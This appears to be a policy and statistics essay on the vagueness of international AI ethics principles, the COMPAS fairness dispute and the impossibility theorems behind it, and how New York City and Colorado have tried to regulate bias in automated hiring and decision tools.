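The OECD text shows how drafters make a principle acceptable. Its original clause on fairness and human oversight, reprinted in 2024, begins with what "AI actors should respect". The drafters defined AI actors as those who play an active part in a system's life cycle, so the term covers the company that trains a hiring tool, the employer who buys it and arguably the recruiter who runs it. All of them are to act according to their "respective roles", but nobody assigned those roles. If the tool rejects too many women, the developer can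 blame the employer's settings and the employer can blame the developer's data. "Should" is also weaker than "shall", which Linos and Pegram treated as typical of firm language in the Paris Principles.

Fairness appears once in this clause, in a list that also includes equality, non-discrimination and social justice. Listing it separately suggests that it means something different from those terms, but the drafters defined "AI system" and "AI actors" and left fairness undefined. One government may take it to mean equal error rates for every group, and another may take it to mean ignoring group membership.

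The drafters did not rank the values either. They called the principles "complementary" and asked readers to consider them "as a whole", so the OECD text gives an employer no guidance when two of them conflict. Jobin and colleagues give an example of such a conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while privacy requires giving people more control over their data.

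In 2019, human oversight was included as an example of a safeguard, "such as capacity for human determination", rather than as a principle of its own. A system that people could override but never did would seem to qualify. Safeguards also had to be "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". The second qualifier is reasonable for most products, but it requires least of developers where nobody yet knows how to supervise a system well.

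The transparency clause is more specific. AI actors should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure", which a company could read as permission to withhold whatever it thinks irresponsible to publish. But under the 2019 clause, people harmed by a system should also be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. A bank that refused a loan without explanation would clearly fail to meet that requirement.

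The OECD principles include no test of compliance, so nobody can fail them. The OECD tracks implementation largely by collecting policies, which cannot show whether, for example, any hiring tool became fairer. By January 2024 it had recorded 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. It found progress on many of the principles, although the measures it listed under human-centred values and fairness were mainly non-binding.

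Some of this vagueness was unavoidable because the same principles had to cover systems as different as spam filters and surgical robots.

### What the OECD changed in 2024

Ministers revised the loosely worded text on 3 May 2024, five years after its adoption, partly to make it easier to implement.

| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | An undefined item in a list of values | Still undefined, though the heading now also mentions privacy |
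| Bias | AI actors should manage risks from "bias" | They should manage risks from "harmful bias" |
| Explaining a result to people it affects | Enough information to understand it | Plain information on data sources, factors, processes "and/or logic", but only "where feasible and useful" |
| Helping people challenge a result that harms them | Plain information on the factors and logic | "Information" that enables a challenge |
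| Human oversight | "Capacity for human determination" | "Capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| Stopping a dangerous system | No specific provision | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission it |

The new text is more detailed but not consistently firmer. More people are now supposed to receive an explanation, and the text lists more of what that explanation should contain. But it also adds the qualifier "where feasible and useful" and no longer specifies what a person needs to challenge a harmful result. That last change looks like a retreat, though the OECD presented the revision of this principle as a clarification.

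The change to "harmful bias" was meant to exclude harmless statistical patterns. The OECD explained that harmful bias includes bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, which does little to clarify which biases are unfair.

The provision on stopping dangerous systems is the clearest addition. The OECD attributed it to discussions about humans losing control of AI, notably at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The provision still does not specify who must build the mechanism or how much harm is "undue".

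### Why so many parties signed

Loose wording let parties with different views sign, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. Critics mostly suspected companies of trying to put off regulation. Mittelstadt found that charge "difficult to dismiss", since the declarations were vague and gave policymakers a reason not to legislate. Mittelstadt also suggested that companies feared for their reputations, but thought this would influence them only while the public was paying attention. Jobin and colleagues reported the same suspicion about regulation, and thought that organisations wrote guidelines partly to shape AI ethics to suit their own priorities. These explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from who stood to benefit, and neither paper gives direct evidence of what a particular company intended.

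Governments' commercial motive is better documented because they stated it in the preamble to the OECD Recommendation. They called trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and hoped to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". A government could therefore support trustworthy AI mainly because it expected such AI to sell better.

Some evidence suggests that governments also valued a common position. When the OECD sent adherents a questionnaire in December 2023, several said the principles helped align their policies internationally, and others had used them as a basis for national strategies. This is only weak evidence of why they joined, because they were answering the organisation that wrote the text, more than four years after the first of them signed.

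Sincere agreement is easiest to find among individuals. The AI researchers Toby Walsh and Stefano Ermon both supported the Asilomar principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons, and the Future of Life Institute published their reasons. Walsh expected the weapons to destabilise the world and to be unable to tell civilians from combatants. Ermon did not want to contribute to techniques that would make wars deadlier. They supported the same principle for different reasons, much as Sunstein described.

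UNESCO's Recommendation is the hardest case to explain by vague wording alone. It states fairly bluntly that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Yet IPS (2021) observed that the member states included countries known to use AI for such surveillance, often against minorities and dissidents. Those governments might argue about what counts as "mass" surveillance, but they had little need to, because they had agreed to apply the text only voluntarily.

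### Two early warnings

Mittelstadt warned in 2019 that the consensus hid "deep political and normative disagreement" and predicted that conflicting practical requirements would "almost certainly emerge" as different sectors applied the principles. Drafters who need the assent of many industries and governments tend to choose abstract words. Some of those words, such as fairness and dignity, are what Gallie called essentially contested concepts, meaning that people will keep disagreeing about how to use them properly.

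Mittelstadt also argued that agreement on a principle does not justify any particular way of applying it. Suppose everyone agrees that AI should be fair, and a company then decides that its hiring tool is fair if it selects men and women at similar rates. That rule is a further moral choice, which the company has to defend separately.

Medicine's principles are about as abstract, yet they work tolerably well. Mittelstadt attributed this to doctors' shared aim of helping the patient, to the ethics committees and licensing boards that judge hard cases, and to the profession's record of revising its codes after failures. Clinicians rarely reason directly from a high-level principle, because hospital policies and precedents already settle much of how it applies. AI developers had no common profession or comparable duty to the people their systems affect, and companies' main duties were to their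 shareholders. If this comparison is right, replacing the vague words would have helped less than creating institutions to interpret them.

*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone et al., 2019) focuses more on conflicts between principles. Using personal data can improve a public service but reduce privacy, and a more accurate prediction may treat some people less equally. The paper argues that researchers should identify and study these tensions directly, because a list of principles is no guide to what to give up when they conflict. These conflicts would remain even if everyone agreed on exactly what fairness and privacy meant.

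Two years later, UNESCO acknowledged that there may be tensions between the values and principles in its Recommendation, and called for "a contextual assessment" that respects proportionality and human rights. This is sensible advice, but whoever carries out the assessment still has to choose between the conflicting principles.

### What the principles gave to later law

Defenders of the principles can reply that vague commitments are useful early on because they put subjects on the agenda and give people a common vocabulary. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges that critics have found the principles vague, but still proposes using a company's own principles as a "North Star" for internal auditors when there are no common standards. The auditors check a system against those principles before release. If a company has promised to avoid unfair bias, an auditor can at least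 ask how it looked for such bias, even if they disagree about what is unfair.

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the most traceable case of influence on law. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition to cover systems with implicit objectives and systems that generate content. It reports that the EU adopted the updated definition in its AI Act, and that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, adopted it in its convention on AI. This contribution is substantial because the definition helps determine which products the law covers.

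The definition is weaker evidence for loose principles, however, because it was among the most precise parts of the OECD text. Governments could also accept it without agreeing on why AI needs regulating, which makes it closer to Sunstein's agreement on particulars than to an agreement that AI should be fair. The principles may still have helped indirectly, because the OECD committee that prepared the revision was also responsible for keeping the whole Recommendation up to date.

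The OECD found that several countries, including Italy and Korea, had built their national AI strategies on the principles. But some adherents told it that their main difficulty was turning the principles into practical measures, and several wanted technical standards and certification.

The EU expert group's vocabulary also lasted. The preamble to the AI Act cites the group's seven requirements. In 2024 the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the phrase the group had used five years earlier.

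## Why fairness split into measures that cannot all be met, 2016 to 2018

Before most AI principles existed, a dispute in the United States had shown that measures of fairness can conflict. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given rating meant about the same risk for black and white defendants. Both sides had figures to support them, and within a year researchers proved that no realistic tool could satisfy both measures of fairness, because police had rearrested the two groups at different rates.

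### Two readings of the same counts

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire that covers matters such as previous arrests, employment and housing, but not race. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked whether police had arrested each defendant for a new offence within two years. They counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, or a "flag". Four measures can be calculated from their counts.

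| Measure | What it compares | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Reoffenders among everyone in the group | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | Flagged people among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | Unflagged people among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
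| Predictive value | Reoffenders among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, the tool had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe instead measured how many of the flagged defendants had reoffended, and found a similar share for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of bias, after finding that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, a property statisticians call calibration.

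*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

A more serious problem is that everyone's figures rely on arrest data, and many offenders are never caught. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group than from the other, the base rates and any comparisons based on them are wrong.

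### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the four measures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the predictive value. The group contains *pN* reoffenders, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. For each correct flag it also produces (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the number of mistaken flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

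FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of reoffenders for every person who does not reoffend, which a developer cannot control. The middle term is the number of mistaken flags per correct one, and the last is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. If the last two terms are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

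Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders missed | 100 | 40 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Others not flagged | 400 | 760 |
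| Predictive value | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet someone in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there. This produces more wrong flags, which fall on a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

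A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If the developer cuts group A's rate to 5% and keeps the predictive value at 80%, the tool catches only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders. If the developer instead lets the tool wrongly flag 160 people in group B, that group's rate rises to 20%, but only half of its flags are correct. Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates at equal predictive value in the Broward data would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. She thought that letting the predictive values differ might be better in some cases.

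### The theorem about risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people given a 30% risk, 30% reoffend.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
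- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof. If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. That average is also a mixture of the reoffenders' average, *s*₁, and everyone else's, *s*₀, which the other two conditions make the same in both groups. So each group's base rate equals *ps*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

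*p*A − *p*B = (*p*A − *p*B)(*s*₁ − *s*₀).

If the base rates differ, *s*₁ − *s*₀ must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities, so a court that dropped COMPAS and relied on judges' estimates of risk would face the same conflict. The conflict would be harder to see because judges rarely write their estimates down.

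None of this shows a court which measure is fair. Kleinberg and colleagues said they did not mean to recommend how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". People can also prefer a measure that neither side used, such as demographic parity, which requires a tool to select the same share of each group whatever the base rates. Hiring audits often apply a similar idea by comparing groups' selection rates, using a figure called the impact ratio. Demographic parity would be an odd goal in a court, because even a tool that predicted perfectly would violate it whenever base rates differed.

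### Does one measure matter more?

The conflict between the measures would matter much less morally if fairness required only one of them. The philosopher Brian Hedden defended roughly this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose coin has a better than even chance of landing heads.

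Hedden imagines two rooms of people, each holding a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads. In room A, twelve people have a 75% chance and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. If the coins land in proportion to their labels, each room gets ten heads, so the base rates are equal. But if we predict heads for everyone whose chance is above 50%, the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The predictive values also differ. Hedden argues that nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room, so equal error rates cannot be necessary for fairness. Of the eleven measures he considers, calibration is the only one he does not rule out as a requirement.

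The example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but it is less clear whether we can learn much about COMPAS from it. A reply on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website notes that each coin's label is evidence about that person, whereas most machine learning predicts what someone will do from data about other people. Lippert-Rasmussen objects on different grounds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that we do not consider a lack of calibration an unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees little reason to treat algorithms differently.

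There is also a decent case for caring about error rates when a flag leads to punishment. If a court jailed flagged defendants for twelve months and released the rest, then at ProPublica's rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would spend on average about two and a half months longer in jail than white defendants. But if scores are not calibrated, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their race. Both complaints are serious, which is probably why the argument continues.

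### Settling for nearly fair

Courts and companies do not need exact equality, and *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that slightly relaxing the requirements lets many models satisfy measures that seemed incompatible. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The two results are consistent, but whether a model can satisfy the measures together depends heavily on how much inequality counts as slight.

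In the Broward data, if COMPAS had had the same error rates for black defendants as for white ones, its predictive value would have been 70% for black defendants and 59% for white ones. That 11-point gap would have replaced gaps of about 20 points in two error rates, but the tool would also have missed many more black reoffenders. People would disagree about whether that is nearly fair.

Better prediction also helps. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show that, for scores calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of the departures from the three conditions always equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the reoffenders and its share of everyone else. In the example above, group A supplies 71% of the reoffenders and 38% of the others, a difference of 33 percentage points. Halving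 the squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another. Because opposite violations can cancel out, a small total does not guarantee that each violation is small.

Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness measures and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. The result is a useful warning against treating a passed audit as proof of fairness. But the proof counts any statistical difference between the groups as a possible violation, and many such differences may be as harmless as the ones between Hedden's rooms.

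### Changing the decision instead

A court can change how it uses a risk score without changing the score itself. Hedden suggests using different risk thresholds for different groups, or reforming the conditions that produce different base rates. A county could also respond to a high score by giving the defendant more help and supervision, in which case a false positive would do much less damage.

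Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, work out a more radical version. Their model assumes that people respond to incentives, so base rates depend partly on what happens to those whom the tool flags. The designer first equalises error rates by randomly altering some of the signals the tool uses, then sets different penalties or rewards for each group until both behave alike. Base rates are now equal, so the measures no longer conflict. But two people with the same classification may face different fines or sentences because of their group, which many people would consider worse than the original problem. A legislature also seems unlikely to vote for this, at least where the groups are races.

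Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the choice of measure deserves so much attention. He asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed, and defendants might still find the score hard to understand or challenge. He thinks unequal error rates are useful as a sign that something may be wrong, but never as a constraint to satisfy. Other recent work mostly accepts that somebody has to choose a measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) advises practitioners to make the choice explicitly for each setting.

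### A disagreement older than the software

The dispute over COMPAS repeated an argument from the 1970s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted researchers to ask whether school and job tests discriminated. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too low or too high a result for members of a group. Robert Thorndike wanted the number of people selected from each group to be in proportion to the number who would succeed. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that these definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership, much the same exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later. By 1976 researchers had also proposed equal error rates and equal predictive values. They never agreed on a definition, and the research largely stopped by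 the end of the decade.

Vague wording therefore did not cause this split. The testers disagreed while using exact formulas, and even one person who wanted both equal error rates and equal predictive values would face a conflict when base rates differed. Measurement exposed a disagreement that the word "fair" had hidden. The COMPAS dispute is weaker evidence of what its participants had believed beforehand, since Northpointe had a product to defend and may have chosen the measure that suited it. The participants had also never signed a common principle, so none of them was abandoning one.

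The wider campaign for algorithmic fairness looks more like an incompletely theorized agreement. In Narayanan's account, computer scientists liked fairness because it gave them a clean mathematical problem, legal scholars because discrimination law already existed, and companies because it threatened them less than calls for deeper reform did. They could work together for years without agreeing on a measure.

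The theorems had been public for more than two years when the OECD's ministers left fairness undefined in May 2019. It is unclear whether the drafters had the theorems in mind, but a statistical definition would have forced the drafters to reject measures that some of their governments or companies might have preferred.

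## Fairness in audits and discrimination laws, 2021 to 2026

Unlike the OECD's ministers, legislators who wanted fair AI had to tell companies what to do. In 2021 New York City's council required employers to publish a measure of bias in their hiring tools, but set no threshold that the tools had to meet. Colorado went further in 2024 by imposing a duty to prevent discrimination by AI, but repealed it before it took effect. Vague wording contributed to both results, but cost, weak enforcement and a change of federal government seem to have mattered more.

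### How New York measures bias in hiring

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) lets employers use an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

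*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains what the law covers. It applies only to jobs done at least some of the time at an office in the city and to remote jobs attached to such an office. It covers tools that sort applications, even if a manager makes the final choice, but not tools that search a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply. The employer is responsible for the audit even if a software company built the tool.

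Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must include the source of the data and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualities the tool assesses. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of illegal use is a separate violation.

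To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor divides a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 120 women and 120 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 48 of the women and 60 of the men.

- Women's selection rate = 48/120 = 0.40
- Men's selection rate = 60/120 = 0.50
- Impact ratio for women = 0.40/0.50 = 0.80

*The Rules of the City of New York* requires these calculations for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

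American regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a possible sign of *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The women's rate in the example is exactly at this 0.80 threshold. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

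The ratio doesn't measure errors. Suppose that 48 of the women and 60 of the men could do the job well. A tool that selected exactly those people would make no mistakes and have an impact ratio of 0.80. A tool that rejected all of them and selected 48 of the other women and the 60 other men would have the same ratio. To tell the two tools apart, an auditor would need to know how well the applicants would have done the job, which is hard to find out for those who weren't hired.

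The ratio also does not show whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job. An employer filling a warehouse post could test applicants on lifting or on their taste in films, and either test might produce a ratio of 0.80. The gap could also be due to chance. With groups of 120, a tool that was equally likely to select a man or a woman would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in eight. The department has not required statistical significance.

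Some ratios are calculated from very few people. In one of the city's own worked examples, the only ratio below 0.80 is the 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this group does, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

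Local Law 144 lets the employer keep using the tool whatever its impact ratio. In the city's second worked example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The employer would have to publish that figure, and other discrimination laws would still apply, but this law requires nothing more. The council thus chose a measure close to demographic parity and left open how much inequality is unfair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

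### Why most employers published nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was largely employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

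These numbers are low, but they do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Under the department's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. The law does not cover a company that gives a tool's score the same weight as experience and an interview, even if the score decides many close cases.

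Each employer makes this judgement for itself and does not have to report it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls that discretion "unfettered". Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for the result. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with nothing on its website has no such tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, is withholding an audit, or has never heard of the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

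Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant sue or prompt a federal investigation, and either might cost more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.80. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were publishing selectively, but that seems more likely than nearly every tool scoring 0.80 or higher. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of those ratios concerned indigenous people.

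More audits appeared later, though not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The law may also have had effects that these counts don't measure. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. That would reduce bias from software, but whether it reduced discrimination depends on how fairly recruiters chose without the tools.

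In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison leaves out employers that published nothing.

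According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. In *Local Law 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

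The phrase "substantially assist" was part of the problem because it postponed a decision about which tools the law should cover. The department then replaced it with three fairly precise tests, but these did not help because an employer can arrange its hiring to meet none of them. Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* notes that, although other changes narrowed the law, the department also brought more tools within the definition by dropping a technical condition from an earlier draft. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that gives job seekers a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. That would make employers' silence easier to interpret, but employers would still fear lawsuits and the department would still have to look for violations.

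### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's legislators tried to regulate discrimination itself. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI to exercise "reasonable care" to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* explains this requirement for developers. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it covered unintended effects. High-risk AI meant systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing.

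Courts would have had to decide what "reasonable care" meant, as they do with rules against careless driving, but the act never came into force.

Polis signed it "with reservations". Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) summarises his letter to legislators, in which he warned of complicated compliance and of a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation. Attempts to amend the act failed in two legislative sessions in 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy campaign group. Legislators did postpone the act's start from February to June 30, 2026.

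On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, calling it "unconstitutionally vague" because it failed to define key terms (The Colorado Sun, 2026). The company also argued that the act would make its chatbot, Grok, promote the state's views on racial justice. Two weeks later the US Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

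The Justice Department objected on constitutional equal protection grounds that the act required companies to prevent unintended disparate impact and exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the government claimed that the act "compels discrimination". A company might have to treat people differently by race or sex to equalize its results across those groups.

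On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI act (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general had already confirmed that the act would not be enforced while a replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Governor Polis signed the replacement on May 14 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

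The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the Colorado AI Act, regulates "automated decision-making technology" in seven areas, including employment, lending, insurance and housing. It drops most of the provisions that opponents of the earlier act had attacked. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the deleted duties, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes companies' complaints about cost.

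| In the 2024 act | Who objected, and why | In the 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination | The Justice Department, because the duty covered unintended impact | No such duty; existing discrimination laws apply, and developers and users are liable according to their share of the fault |
| An exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination | The Justice Department, because it permitted unequal treatment | No such exemption |
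| Key terms without definitions | xAI, because officials could enforce them arbitrarily | A new test, "materially influence", which the act defines and the attorney general may clarify |
| Impact assessments | Companies, because of the cost and burden | No assessments; companies keep records for at least three years |

Under the new act, a company must tell people that it uses such technology in decisions about them. If the technology materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not require companies to test their tools for bias, and EPIC criticised legislators for removing the old act's testing and safety requirements.

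The replacement looks rather like one of Sunstein's agreements on particulars. Legislators did not need a common view of algorithmic discrimination to agree that a rejected applicant should receive an explanation. They stopped trying to define a fair result and kept the requirements that someone can check by reading the letter an applicant receives.

Even so, Colorado now has the same problem as New York in deciding how much a tool must influence a decision before the law applies. A tool "materially influences" a decision if its output affects the outcome and is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning one that is more than trivial. In August the attorney general's office offered a low and a high threshold for that phrase and asked for comments, as the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

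The two camps responded predictably to the next draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption about when a tool has material influence, and for no duties to apply until at least twelve months after the final rules. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the act to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

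Vague wording explains only a little of the repeal. Polis stated his reservations on the day he signed, and companies complained openly about the cost, so the 2024 text did not conceal their disagreement. Legislators were already trying to change the act in 2025, well before the lawsuit. xAI's complaint about undefined terms is the best evidence against the wording, but the company also opposed the act's purpose. The Justice Department objected to the inclusion of unintended impact, which was clear enough. Requiring every tool to have an impact ratio of at least 0.80 would have answered the charge of vagueness but strengthened the department's objection.

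### Two federal meanings of bias

The Justice Department's position reversed earlier federal policy. In October 2022 the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document that defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" disfavouring people because of race, sex or other protected traits. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, published guidance on hiring algorithms. The commission advised employers to check their tools for disparate impact, suggested the four-fifths rule as a rough first test, and warned that they could be liable even if another company had designed the tool.

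President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. According to the order, such liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued, and so undermines equal treatment. The order could not repeal the liability, because Congress had written it into employment law in 1991.

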